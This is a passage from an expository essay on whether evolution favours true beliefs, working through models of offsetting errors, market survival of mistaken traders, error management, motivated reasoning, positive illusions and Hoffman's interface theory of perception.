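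The criterion can also favour causes outside the body over patterns on the retina. In Roche and Sober's example, a model with ten kinds of retinal pattern gives the data a probability of 9/10, and a model with only flies gives them 1/10. The retinal model still scores worse (about −10.1 against −3.3) because it has ten free parameters and the fly model has one.

These scores measure expected predictive accuracy, not the probability that a model is true. Roche and Sober don't claim that their causal assumption is an adequate theory of content, and they set desires aside, so their method can't decide between Paul's odd pairs and ordinary ones. But it counts against the simplest form of charity, on which an interpretation that makes all of someone's beliefs true is always better than one that makes only 90 per cent of them true. Davidson would have rejected the example, since he thought only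 creatures with a language have thoughts, but Roche and Sober say their argument applies to speakers too. Their argument is less of a threat to Lewis's version of charity, on which beliefs should be reasonable given a creature's experience, because it may be reasonable for a frog to mistake a pellet for a fly.

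## Can offsetting errors in belief and desire survive selection?

Plantinga imagined creatures whose false beliefs and odd desires cancel out, but he did not work out how they would fare against creatures that had neither. Economists have studied this problem because they usually assume that people choose well, yet people in experiments repeatedly choose badly. Early writers such as Milton Friedman tended to think that bad decision-makers would not last. Waldman (1994), in *Systematic Errors and the Theory of Natural Selection*, showed that they can persist in a species that reproduces sexually, even when a better design is available.

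### Two errors and two parents

Waldman applied his result to people's judgement of their own ability. As Dobbs and Molho (2002) describe his model in *Evolution and Sub-Optimal Behaviour*, people inherit one trait that determines how they estimate their ability and another that determines how lazy they are. Someone who overestimates her ability but isn't lazy works too hard, because she expects more from each hour than it yields. Someone who is lazy but judges her ability accurately works too little. Someone with both errors may work about the right amount. If she thinks an hour's work achieves 50% more than it does, and also minds the hour 50% more than she should, she will work exactly as long as a person with neither error. In this model, overestimating her ability helps only because it offsets her laziness.

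A combination like this is a second-best adaptation if changing either trait alone would lower its owner's fitness but changing both would raise it. Suppose four types have the following illustrative fitnesses.

| | Ordinary desire | Unusual desire |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| False belief | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Suppose everyone has the offsetting pair, and a rare mutant appears with a true belief and an ordinary desire. The mutant leaves 1.00/0.98, or about 1.02, times as many offspring as its rivals. If the species reproduces asexually, all those offspring inherit both changes, so the mutant's descendants increase their share by about 2 per cent each generation and eventually take over.

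If the species reproduces sexually, the mutant will almost certainly mate with someone who has the offsetting pair. Under free recombination, each child is equally likely to get a trait from either parent, independently of the other trait, so only a quarter of the mutant's children inherit both changes. In a population of constant size, individuals have two children each on average, since every child has two parents. The mutant has about 2.04, of whom an average of 0.51 inherit both changes. A thousand such mutants in a very large population would leave about 510 in the next generation, then 260, then 133. Half of the mutant's children inherit one change without the other, but their fitness is only 0.80, so their descendants dwindle too.

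The dilution protects whichever combination is already common. In this example, the accurate type, with true beliefs and ordinary desires, would spread only if it made up nearly half the population at the start. Once it was common, the offsetting pair could not invade. So Waldman's model explains how an offsetting pair can persist, but not how it arose. His result helps Plantinga only if something else had already given our ancestors the false beliefs and the desires that offset them.

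Dobbs and Molho extended the model to any number of traits. With two traits and random mating, a type is stable if it is fitter than both types that differ from it in one trait, and more than a third as fit as the best type. This last threshold falls to a seventh when three traits differ and a fifteenth when four do, because fewer children inherit all of the better design. In one of their examples, a patient, lazy type of low ability with a fitness of 1.63 resists invasion by a type with a fitness of 2.32.

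But the dilution is weaker if accurate mutants tend to mate with one another. By their formula, the offsetting pair in the table would lose its protection if more than about 96 per cent of the accurate mutants mated only with one another, or if the genes for the two traits were so close together on a chromosome that recombination separated them less than about 2 per cent of the time. Neither seems likely for traits as complicated as a way of forming beliefs and a set of desires, although nobody knows which genes would be involved.

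### When errors come in small steps

The table leaves out any type that is slightly less mistaken. In *The Endowment Effect as Blessing*, Frenkel, Heller and Teper (2017) use an example from barter to argue that this omission matters.

Two traders each know the value of their own good but not the other's. People keep their best goods and offer the rest, so a partner's willingness to trade is evidence that his good is poor. A "cursed" trader overlooks this and expects an average good, so he trades too much. A trader with the endowment effect overvalues what he owns, so he trades too little. Frenkel and colleagues note that it is natural to count the endowment effect as part of a person's preferences, in which case a trader with both biases has a false belief and an unusual desire.

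Suppose goods are worth anything from 1 to 3 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and each is worth a third more to the other trader. If everyone else is accurate, they offer goods worth up to 2. These are worth 1.5 on average to their owners and therefore 2 to whoever receives them, so no one should give up a good worth more than 2. A fully cursed trader expects a good of average value, worth 2 to its owner and 2.67 to him, and would give up goods worth up to 2.67. But if he also values his own good at 2.67 when it is worth 2, he stops at 2 like everyone else.

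The right degree of attachment cancels the false expectation in every barter of this kind. But when anyone can see how good the goods are, the false expectation never arises, and the attachment just makes the trader refuse good offers. Fixed desires had the same limit in the waterhole example. Frenkel and colleagues assume that a small share of life, p, consists of activities in which the biases do harm.

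If the biases can take any size, the pair is no longer a second-best adaptation. Suppose the two biases cancel exactly, any mismatch between them reduces fitness by the square of the mismatch, and reducing either bias raises fitness in the rest of life by 0.01 times the reduction. A mutation that reduces one bias by 0.1 gains 0.001 but loses 0.01, so selection opposes it. A mutation that reduces the bias by 0.001 gains 0.00001 and loses only a tenth of that, so selection favours it. Under Frenkel and colleagues' assumptions, the only combination that no mutant can invade is the one with no biases.

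The population can take a very long time to reach accuracy. They find that, from any starting point, it first moves fairly quickly to a state in which the two biases roughly compensate for each other. It then drifts towards accuracy through a series of small mutations, which number at least of the order of 1/p, so the biases last longer when they do harm less often.

Offsetting pairs could therefore be common without being stable, since a species might be only part of the way through its drift. The first stage also helps explain how a pair could arise. Once a population has one error, selection favours a second that makes up for it, though this doesn't explain the first error.

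### Misjudged odds

The first error may come from a limit on how well a brain can represent what outcomes are worth. *Second-best probability weighting* (Herold and Netzer, 2023) starts from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people become less sensitive to gains and losses as these get larger, so a gain of 200 feels less than twice as good as a gain of 100. They also give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Herold and Netzer propose that this distorted weighting of probabilities makes up for the distorted valuation of gains and losses.

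Suppose a hunter feels gains and losses in proportion to their square roots. He can join a hunt that brings a gain of 16 with probability 0.1 and a loss of 1 with probability 0.9. On average the hunt is worth 0.1 × 16 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.7, so he should go. But to him it feels like 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5, so if he judges the probability correctly, he stays home. Now suppose he also takes the square root of the odds. The odds of success are 1 to 9, which he treats as 1 to 3, or a probability of 0.25. The hunt then feels like 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25, and he goes.

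In an earlier version, *Probability Weighting as Evolutionary Second-best*, Herold and Netzer (2011) prove that this correction works for every prospect with one possible gain and one possible loss if felt value is a power of actual value, such as its square root. For other value functions of the same general shape, it works only partly. With more than two outcomes, no distortion that depends on probabilities alone can correct every choice, but the remaining loss of fitness can be small. In a simulation with two gains and two losses, an undistorted agent had an average fitness of 0.2714, and an agent that felt values as their square roots but had the best distortion of probabilities averaged 0.2707.

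Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, could also be offset by an error in belief. If losses count one and a half times as much as gains, the best correction in the simple case is to multiply the perceived odds of a gain by one and a half, which would make a loss-averse person an optimist. Teaching people to judge probabilities correctly could therefore make their choices worse if their feelings about gains and losses stayed the same.

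Herold and Netzer take the distorted desires as given and treat the beliefs as adapting to them, the reverse of the waterhole cases. They suggest that our ancestors may have evolved a way of valuing outcomes when their choices were simple, and a way of handling probabilities only later. They also cite Jeffrey Ely's argument that in a complex species, small repairs that leave the rest unchanged are much more likely than a complete redesign. A species could then keep relying on such repairs permanently, even without sexual reproduction.

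The distorted probabilities may not be beliefs. A man who hears that the chance of winning a prize is one in ten, and who would repeat this if asked, may still choose as if it were one in four. His choices alone don't show whether he misjudges the odds or gives the prize more importance than his feelings about it suggest. So the model makes it plausible that one distortion evolved to offset another, but it is weaker evidence that evolution gave us false beliefs.

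### The patient gambler

Economists have also asked whether markets get rid of traders with false beliefs. A trader who is wrong about the future makes bad bets and loses money to traders who are right, so one might expect accurate traders to end up with all the wealth. Alvaro Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley, in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), worked out when this happens.

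The clearest results are for complete markets, in which people can buy a claim that pays out in any possible state of the world, so that they can bet on everything. Traders differ in their beliefs and in their discount factors. A discount factor is the weight someone gives to consuming something one period later instead of now, so a higher one means more patience. If the economy's total wealth stays within fixed bounds, a trader's survival depends on

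log(discount factor) − relative entropy of the trader's beliefs from the truth.

The relative entropy is the average, using the true probabilities, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the believed one. It is zero if the beliefs are exactly right and positive otherwise. If a trader's score is lower than someone else's, that trader's share of consumption shrinks towards zero.

Suppose people bet repeatedly on a fair coin. One trader believes that the probability of heads is 0.6 and has a discount factor of 0.97. Another correctly believes that it is 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.95. The first trader's relative entropy is

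0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204

using natural logarithms. The scores are:

- Mistaken trader: log(0.97) − 0.0204 = −0.0509
- Accurate trader: log(0.95) − 0 = −0.0513

The mistaken trader has the higher score, and in the long run he displaces the accurate one. We can see why if both have logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of consumption is worth the same to them. The mistaken trader's bets multiply his wealth relative to the accurate trader's by 1.2 when the coin lands heads and by 0.8 when it lands tails. After one of each, his relative wealth is 0.96 of what it was, a loss of about 2 per cent per toss. But he also saves more, which multiplies his relative wealth by 0.97/0.95 per toss, a gain of about 2.1 per cent.

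If the two traders were equally patient, the mistaken one would have only the loss, and the accurate one would displace him, though luck would hide this for about the first 100 tosses. With the unequal discount factors, the gap between their scores is so small that luck would outweigh it for over 200,000 tosses.

The mistaken trader's patience is an unusual desire that makes up for his false belief, but only in its effect on his wealth. A creature with an offsetting belief and desire would behave like an accurate one, whereas the mistaken trader bets badly and saves a lot. A trader who was both accurate and patient would score −0.0305 and displace both of the others, because wealth passes whole from one day to the next, as a genome does in asexual reproduction, and so the advantage is not diluted.

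To correct the mistaken trader's bets, a desire would have to make money matter less to him after heads and more after tails, by exactly the factors that cancel his error. A dislike of spending on days when the coin landed heads would not be enough, since his winnings also pay for everything he buys later. The adjustment would have to apply to all his later spending and grow with every toss. Animals at the waterhole could make up for a wrong prior with fixed desires because each visit was a separate choice, but a fixed adjustment eventually fails when the results of bets accumulate.

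It can also be hard to be accurate enough to survive. Blume and Easley show that, other things being equal, the market favours traders who learn by Bayes's rule and whose priors do not exclude the truth, and that among these it favours those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate. In a later paper, they add that their earlier conditions are necessary for survival but not sufficient.

### What changes when people cannot bet on everything

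Blume and Easley show that accurate traders may fail to win in incomplete markets, where some claims are not for sale. In these markets, the shape of people's utility functions can affect who survives. Suppose the only way to save is to buy one asset, and a trader overestimates what it will pay. Depending on his utility function, he may save more because he expects a high return, or less because he thinks a smaller amount will be enough. If he saves more, his mistake can make him richer, and an accurate trader cannot buy a claim that bets directly against it.

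Evolution is more like an incomplete market than a complete one. In a complete market, a trader who is wrong about the probability of any event will pay too much for some claim. An animal, however, faces only the choices its surroundings offer. If it misjudges how often predators come but runs on the right occasions, a neighbour with accurate beliefs gains no advantage from the mistake.

Another difference is that a market changes how much wealth the holders of each belief have, not how many of them there are, and a ruined trader may go on believing that the coin favours heads. Selection among traders can also make prices less accurate because, as *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out, a market that selects the most accurate individual loses any accuracy that came from opposite biases cancelling out. If two equally wealthy and patient traders believe that a fair coin lands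 heads with probability 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, their average is exactly right. An equally patient newcomer who believes the probability is 0.52 will displace them both, leaving prices slightly wrong.

So the market models show that selection can work against false beliefs on any subject if people can bet on everything and their gains and losses accumulate, but they do not show that evolution produces true beliefs. Even under those conditions, somebody has to be able to settle the bets. A tribesman who believes in tiger-witches would price claims on tigers as well as anyone else, and would lose money only if some claim's payout depended on whether witches exist.

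## When does a false belief serve an organism better than a true one?

In the economists' models, a false belief helped its owner only by making up for some other fault, such as laziness or a distorted sense of value. Some philosophers and psychologists think that false beliefs can also help a creature without such faults, because one kind of mistake often does far more harm than the opposite kind. For example, mistaking a snake for a stick can be fatal, while the reverse mistake wastes only a few steps.

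### How likely must a danger be?

Suppose that a needless precaution costs C_false, and that failing to take a necessary one costs C_miss. If the probability of danger is p, taking the precaution costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, and not taking it costs p × C_miss. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

With costs of 1 and 99, one should act whenever the probability of danger is above 0.01. (For the animal that hears a rustle, fleeing costs 1 in any case, so failing to flee from a predator costs 49 more than fleeing would have. The threshold is 1/50, the same 0.02 as before.)

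McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, point out that the threshold falls fastest when one mistake is only slightly worse than the other. It is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad and 0.1 if one is nine times as bad as the other, but it falls by just another 0.09 if the ratio rises from nine to 99. They imagine George Clooney in a bar, where a missed opportunity is so much worse for him than a slap that he needs only a 1 per cent chance of success. If he knows that 2 per cent of women would welcome him, he will approach every woman he meets and be slapped 98 per cent of the time, without holding any false belief.

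The same caution can also come from a false belief. Suppose that 2 in every 100 stick-like things on a path are snakes, and that treading on a snake is 99 times as bad as stepping round a stick. An accurate walker puts the chance of a snake at 0.02. This is above 0.01, the threshold at which stepping round becomes worthwhile for him, so he steps round everything. A nervous walker multiplies the odds of a snake by 99 and puts the chance at 0.67. He minds a snakebite no more than a detour, so his threshold is 0.5, and he steps round everything too. The two would act alike at any other true probability, because the odds of a snake are better than 1 to 99 exactly when 99 times those odds are better than even.

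Suppose that both men also hunt snakes for food, by throwing stones from a safe distance. Throwing at a stick loses 1, and letting a snake go loses a meal worth 1. The right threshold for this task is therefore 0.5, and both men use it.

| | Estimated chance of a snake | Loss per 100 things on the path | Loss per 100 things when hunting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate man | 0.02 | 98 | 2 |
| Nervous man | 0.67 | 98 | 98 |

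The nervous man throws stones at everything solely because of his belief. To correct this, he would need another unusual desire that applied only to hunting.

He also needs to be indifferent to snakebites. If he feared snakes as much as he should, he would count the danger twice, once in his belief and once in his fear, and would step round anything whose true chance of being a snake was above about one in 10,000.

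The effect of a constant exaggeration may not last. McKay and Dennett note that people wearing lenses that invert or distort their vision make serious mistakes at first but adjust within days. Similarly, someone whose alarm clock is ten minutes fast will stop hurrying once he finds out. An exaggerated sense of danger would keep its effect only if the rest of the mind could not learn to discount it.

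### Better safe than sorry

Stephen Stich argued that evolution need not make us reliable, because some errors do more harm than others. In a passage from 1990 that McKay and Dennett quote, he considers an omnivore judging whether a type of food is poisonous. If it wrongly judges the food poisonous, it misses one food among many, but if it wrongly judges the food safe, it may die. Because selection depends on reproductive success rather than truth, Stich concludes that it may favour a way of reasoning that infers danger from slight evidence, even though this produces more false beliefs than waiting for more evidence would.

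In *Rationality, Reliability, and Natural Selection*, Feldman (1988) agrees with this conclusion but rejects some of Stich's other criticisms, which he thinks rest on unsupported readings of psychological experiments.

Daniel Dennett replied to Stich that false beliefs are advantageous only in rare circumstances. In his own example, an animal may do best to believe that it can't beat some rivals it could beat, because this protects it against bad days and lucky blows. Nanay (2023), in *The selective advantage of representing correctly*, doubts that such circumstances are rare.

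A more serious problem is that Stich's omnivore can avoid the food without believing that it is poisonous. McKay and Dennett compare this to looking before we cross a quiet road. We believe only that a car might be coming, which is true even if none is. If we had to bet our lives on whether a car was coming, we would bet that none was. As in the snake hunt, both mistakes would be equally bad, so we would choose whichever possibility seemed more likely.

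Stich's argument is stronger for creatures whose beliefs don't come in degrees. If a mouse runs only when it is in a state that means "cat", and has no weaker state that means "possibly a cat", it should be in that state far more often than a cat is present.

Christopher Stephens called this the "better safe than sorry" argument, and in a 2001 paper he asked when true beliefs are selectively advantageous. The answer depends largely on how many different decisions rely on the same belief. The nervous man loses 0.96 more than the accurate man for each thing he sees while hunting. Suppose his exaggeration also saves him 0.01 every time he sees a stick-like thing, perhaps because a crude snake detector uses less energy. The exaggeration is then worth having only if he is hunting on fewer than about one in 96 of those occasions.

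### Biased acts and biased beliefs

Haselton and Buss's error management theory applies the same reasoning to human psychology. It predicts that men overestimate women's sexual interest. It also predicts that women underestimate men's willingness to commit, because a woman whose partner abandoned her after sex would have lost more than one who waited longer to have children. Psychologists have used the theory to explain why people expect an approaching sound to arrive sooner than it does, and why they readily suspect that food is contaminated.

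McKay and Efferson object that researchers in this field often treat evidence of biased action as evidence of biased belief. They quote a paper by Haselton and Nettle that defines adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". On this definition, Clooney would believe that every woman he approaches is attracted to him. Coughing is another example of biased action. Most coughs probably protect us from nothing, but we cough often because an unnecessary cough does much less harm than a disease. We needn't suppose that the body has misjudged the danger.

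If a man starts approaching more women, he may have come to think that success is more likely, that a missed opportunity matters more, or that he is more often in places where a slap matters less. He may even think success is less likely but care more about it. His behaviour doesn't show which of these has happened.

McKay and Efferson add that, other things being equal, no beliefs serve a creature better than those that follow from Bayes's rule. A creature deals best with an approaching object by correctly estimating when it will arrive and getting ready early. A biased estimate is an advantage only if something prevents the creature from making an accurate one.

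In *The evolution of error*, Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues suggest what might prevent accurate beliefs from evolving. A biased belief might take the brain fewer resources or less time to produce, or be easier to evolve from existing mechanisms. Selection might also be unable to reach a more accurate design because the intermediate steps would be harmful, as in Waldman's model. These explanations are all plausible, but anyone using them to explain a particular bias has to show that one of them applies. Johnson and colleagues also argue that biases should be the norm, because two kinds of mistake will almost never have been equally harmful throughout evolution. This is a good reason to expect biased actions, but a much weaker reason to expect biased beliefs. They cite Foster and Kokko's model of superstition in support, but Foster and Kokko deliberately assume nothing about what animals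 believe.

### Experiments on biased belief

An experiment can separate belief from caution by making both kinds of mistake equally bad for the participant. Wilke and Barrett (2009) did this with a computer game in which people foraged for things such as fruit and birds' nests. After each hit or miss, participants predicted whether the next attempt would be a hit, and they earned the same amount for every correct prediction. The sequences were as random as coin tosses, but participants expected streaks for every kind of resource and kept expecting them as the game went on.

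Predicting streaks seems to reveal a false belief, but McKay and Efferson point out that no way of guessing does better than any other when the outcomes are random. Someone who knew this could have predicted streaks without lowering their expected winnings. McKay and Efferson propose telling people in advance that a sequence contains exactly 50 hits and 50 misses. If the first two outcomes are hits, the chance of a third is 48 in 98, so anyone who predicts another hit can expect to win less than by predicting a miss.

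The evidence on sexual interest has a different problem. Abbey (1982) had pairs of strangers, each a man and a woman, talk briefly while hidden observers watched. Male observers saw more sexual intent in the women than female observers did. Since both groups watched the same conversations, at least one seems to have been biased, but the comparison doesn't show which, because the women might have seen too little. McKay and Efferson add that men and women may have begun with different expectations, each justified by past experience, although they find Haselton and Buss's evidence against this convincing.

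Harris and colleagues (2009) directly varied how much harm one mistake could do. They asked people to estimate the chance that a child walking through an orchard would pick a poisonous apple. In one version, the child's father could do nothing to stop him. In the other, the father would hear the estimate and could then decide to put up a fence. People gave higher estimates when the father could act on them.

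In *Bayes or Pascal?*, Rigoli (2026) regards effects like this as perhaps the best evidence for motivated reasoning, in which what people want influences what they believe. But if a high estimate may lead someone to build a fence, giving one is also an act that could protect the child. A participant might therefore exaggerate a danger they privately thought small, just as the animals that were fined for their errors might report something other than what they believed.

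### Choosing what to believe

Rigoli's mathematical model of motivated reasoning has two stages. In the first, the mind unconsciously uses Bayes's rule to work out how probable each hypothesis is. In the second, it works out the expected value of accepting each one, taking into account what acceptance would be worth if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. The hypothesis with the highest expected value becomes the person's conscious belief. Rigoli compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because of what one stands to gain if he exists.

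Rigoli's main example is the head of an oil company. Suppose the probability that climate change is real, given the evidence, is 0.7. Accepting climate change is worth 2 to her whether or not it is real, while dismissing it as a hoax is worth 8 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong.

- Accepting climate change: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 2
- Dismissing it: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 8 = 2.4

She therefore sincerely believes that climate change is a hoax, although her unconscious estimate favours it.

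In this model, hoping that something is true doesn't make a person believe it. If the executive would be happier in a world with a stable climate, she would be happier there whichever belief she held, so her hope adds the same amount to both totals. Only what she gains or loses by holding each belief can make a difference between them. Rigoli argues that this model fits the evidence better than the idea that people give higher prior probabilities to what they want. Reviews of experiments on that idea have found mixed results, with some studies reporting optimism, others pessimism and others neither. There is less research on unequal losses, but Rigoli finds its results more consistent.

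If Rigoli is right, conscious beliefs partly do what desires do, but a separate, unconscious estimate still depends only on the evidence. Whether the false belief harms the executive depends on which of the two guides her other decisions. It may do her little harm if she relies on the unconscious estimate when deciding whether to buy a house by the sea, but if she relies on the conscious belief, she is in the same position as the nervous man who hunts snakes.

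### Beliefs with effects of their own

If a false belief helps only by making a creature more cautious or bolder, a different threshold for acting would have the same effect. But some false beliefs may help in other ways. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others. A liar who knows the truth may give himself away, so as people get better at spotting lies, selection favours liars who believe what they say. Rigoli mentions that self-deception may also help because people may punish a sincere mistake less severely than a lie.

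One objection is that someone who believes his own lie can't make use of the truth. If a man convinces himself and his neighbours that there is no food in the next valley when there is, he won't go there to eat it. This objection might not apply to Rigoli's model if the man's unconscious estimate still led him to the food, but the man would then have to explain why he was there.

In 2009, McKay and Dennett knew of no direct evidence for Trivers's theory, and a preliminary study by McKay, Novello and Taylor gave some evidence against it. Strangers talked briefly in groups, then each played a game with every other member of their group in which both players could cooperate or cheat. Afterwards, participants could choose one partner to double the stakes with. They were less likely to choose people who scored high on a questionnaire measuring self-deception, which suggests that those people seemed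 less trustworthy. But the questionnaire measured a general tendency to deceive oneself, not whether people tell a particular lie better when they believe it.

Overconfidence might also benefit people by convincing others of their worth, but McKay and Dennett found no good evidence that others are convinced. It could still help in a fight without impressing anyone. In a 2011 model by Johnson and Fowler, rivals compete for a resource without knowing exactly how strong the others are. Overconfidence can evolve if the resource is worth more than 1.5 times the loss from a fight, or more than 0.7 times in another version of the model. But according to Johnson and colleagues, a fully informed fighter who placed a suitable premium on risk would behave in the same way. The model therefore explains bold behaviour, and gives grounds for expecting false beliefs only because they require less information.

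Religious belief could be useful if people who think a god is watching are less likely to cheat and be caught. In an experiment by Bering, McLeod and Shackelford, some students heard in passing that the ghost of a dead student had been seen in the testing room. They were less willing to cheat in a competitive computer task than students who had not heard this. But the experimenters didn't record whether the students believed in ghosts. McKay and Dennett point out that a person may tremble on a glass floor above the Grand Canyon while believing that she is perfectly safe. The students may likewise have reacted to the ghost story without believing it.

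### Positive illusions

McKay and Dennett accept only positive illusions as good candidates for false beliefs that evolved because they are themselves useful. Positive illusions are unrealistically favourable beliefs about oneself, one's prospects or the people one loves. In one study they cite, 95 per cent of people judged their partner more favourably than the average partner on qualities such as intelligence and warmth. In another, 86 per cent of parents thought their child had more good qualities than the average child. If "average" means the median, many of these people must be wrong. Such beliefs might keep couples together and make parents more devoted, although the parenting study measured parents' satisfaction, not how well their children did.

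McKay and Dennett cite a study by Reed and colleagues (1994) as evidence that illusions improve health. It followed gay men diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier. The data come from the late 1980s, when the disease was usually fatal, and two thirds of the men had died by the end of the study. Those who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months earlier than those who scored low. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, time since diagnosis, self-reported health and number of symptoms. But the study was observational, and some men may have accepted death because they noticed a decline that these measures missed.

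Positive illusions might improve health by reducing the body's response to stress. Taylor and colleagues (2003) found that healthy adults who thought especially well of themselves had smaller cardiovascular responses to stress and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol. If so, selection could in principle have reduced the stress response directly, without any false belief. McKay and Dennett think that because evolution works with whatever is available, it probably had to misinform the whole person to achieve the effect. That is possible, but the health studies don't show it, and longer survival among people who are already ill doesn't necessarily mean more descendants.

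Even if McKay and Dennett are right, being false is not what makes these beliefs useful. A mother who thinks her child is exceptional may look after him better whether or not he is. Selection would favour a tendency to think well of one's children regardless of the evidence, and some parents would be right by luck. Such a bias would be safest where experience rarely contradicts it. A parent can overestimate a child's charm for years, whereas overestimating one's own ability to fight may soon prove fatal.

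### Representations that guide action

Nanay argues that selection does not favour true beliefs in general, because the kind of reliability that serves an animal best depends on its environment. The argument uses Peter Godfrey-Smith's distinction between two kinds of reliability. A mouse that takes everything approaching it for a cat never misses a cat, but is usually wrong when it thinks it has found one. A mouse that waits until it smells a cat and sees whiskers is usually right, but misses any cat that has lost its whiskers. An animal with limited senses can usually improve one kind of reliability only by reducing the other. Not missing food matters more where food is scarce and nothing poisonous looks like it, while avoiding false identifications matters more where poisonous mushrooms look like apples.

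Nanay makes an exception for representations that directly guide movement, such as an animal's representation of an apple's position, size and weight in relation to its own body. An animal needs to represent an object's position correctly whether it wants to eat the object or dodge it. Nanay also uses this point to answer Stich, who had argued that we can identify the truths that matter to selection only circularly, as the ones that increase fitness.

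Nanay claims that selection favours the mechanism for representing things correctly, even though a correct representation can be fatal on a particular occasion. If someone throws a grenade at me and I judge its position correctly, I may catch it and die. But the same ability would have allowed me to duck, and an animal without it could hardly eat, flee or mate.

He also argues that the two kinds of reliability go together, because an animal that nearly always represents each position correctly when something is there can't often place things where they are not. This is true on average, but not for every position. Suppose food is straight ahead 99 per cent of the time and to the left 1 per cent of the time, and the animal represents each position correctly 95 per cent of the time. It will be right in 95 per cent of cases overall. But it will place food on the left in 5.9 per cent of all cases,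 correctly in only 0.95 per cent and wrongly in 4.95 per cent. So when it reaches left, it will be wrong about five times in six.

With these representations too, it matters whether one kind of error does more harm than the other. A man who jumps across a stream loses little by jumping too far, but gets wet if he doesn't jump far enough. He could allow for this by seeing the stream as wider than it is, or by seeing its width correctly and jumping a little further. Now suppose he has to throw a bag to a friend on the far bank, and throwing too far is as bad as not throwing far enough. If he sees the width correctly, he can aim at his friend, but if he sees the stream as wider than it is, he will throw the bag over his friend's head.

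This example supports Nanay, provided that accurate perception is available and the man uses the same representation for both tasks. If he estimated width separately for jumping and throwing, his estimate for jumping could be wrong without affecting his throw. Nanay's argument doesn't extend to beliefs in general. He thinks that the representations that guide movement are probably unconscious and very different from beliefs. An animal that locates a red, round object perfectly may also still mistake a poisonous mushroom for an apple.

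## Does evolved perception track the world or only payoffs?

Nanay thinks that selection favours correct representations at least where they guide movement directly. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman denies even that. In *The interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash compare what we see to a computer's desktop. A file's icon may be blue, but the file itself is not. The icon is useful because it lets us open or delete the file without knowing how the machine works. On their theory, evolution similarly shaped our senses to guide behaviour, not to show us what the world is like.

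In a handbook chapter, Hoffman notes that rival theories all assume that space, time and shape are appropriate terms for describing objective reality. He claims that the "Fitness Beats Truth" theorem shows that these theories are wrong.

### Two ways to use the same senses

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, imagine animals competing for territories or food. An animal can't observe the state of a territory directly, but each state produces one of a limited number of percepts. The animal knows how common each state is and how much fitness it would bring. By Bayes's rule, it can therefore work out how probable each state is given a percept. It could then choose in two ways:

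- **Truth:** for each percept, find the single most probable state, then choose the percept whose most probable state has the highest fitness.
- **Fitness-only:** for each percept, work out the expected fitness over all the possible states, then choose the percept with the highest.

In their example, there are three foods and two percepts.

| | Fitness | Probability given percept 1 | Probability given percept 2 |
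|---|---|---|---|
| Food A | 20 | 1/13 | 3/15 |
| Food B | 4 | 9/13 | 3/15 |
| Food C | 3 | 3/13 | 9/15 |

An animal using the Truth strategy takes percept 1 for food B, which is worth 4, and percept 2 for food C, which is worth 3. It therefore chooses percept 1 and gains 5 on average. An animal using the Fitness-only strategy calculates that percept 1 is worth 5 on average and percept 2 is worth 6.6, so it chooses percept 2.

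The theorem concerns large or infinite populations in which both strategies have the same senses, prior and fitness function. With n percepts, Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction with probability at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), measured over all possible fitness functions and priors. This lower bound is 1/3 for four percepts and 0.8 for 11, and it approaches 1 as n grows. It is uninformative for three percepts or fewer.

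The Fitness-only strategy chooses the percept with the highest expected fitness by definition, so the Truth strategy can at best equal it. The bound depends on how often the two agree. Prakash and colleagues put this at 2/(n − 1), counting possible choices as if a fitness function could take any form. Real payoffs are more regular. If similar states have similar payoffs and each percept covers a narrow range of states, the most probable state has about the same payoff as the average one, and Truth loses little fitness. If every state had its own percept, the two strategies would always agree.

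Truth loses because it acts on the most likely state and ignores the chance that it is wrong, so an animal using it would stay after a rustle, like the animal that always heard wind. Fitness-only uses more information about the world than Truth does, because an animal needs the probability of every food to calculate the 6.6. The theorem therefore shows that acting on accurate degrees of belief is better than acting on a best guess. It doesn't show that an animal does better without representing the world. It also doesn't test whether space and shape are the right terms for describing reality, since both strategies use the same list of states.

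### Sorting by payoff

Hoffman's better argument compares animals with different senses. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, illustrate it with a frog whose eggs hatch only in water that is neither too salty nor too fresh. Suppose there are 11 equally common levels of salinity, and the payoffs for laying eggs at each, from freshest to saltiest, are 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. The frog sees every pool as either red or green, and must choose between two pools picked at random.

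A frog that sees levels 4 to 8 as green and the rest as red should prefer green, and it will gain 13.6 per choice on average. A frog that could distinguish all 11 levels would gain 14.4, and one that chose blindly would gain 10.2. If a frog's colours divide the pools by amount, so that every red pool is fresher than every green one or the reverse, it can gain at most 11.9. By Hoffman's definitions, this frog perceives veridically because its colours preserve the order of the amounts, while the frog that sorts by payoff has an "interface". In his simulations with a single payoff function, veridical perceivers almost always died out.

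Sorting by payoff has this advantage only when categories are scarce. With three colours, for low, medium and high salinity, a frog could preserve the order and still pick out the middle.

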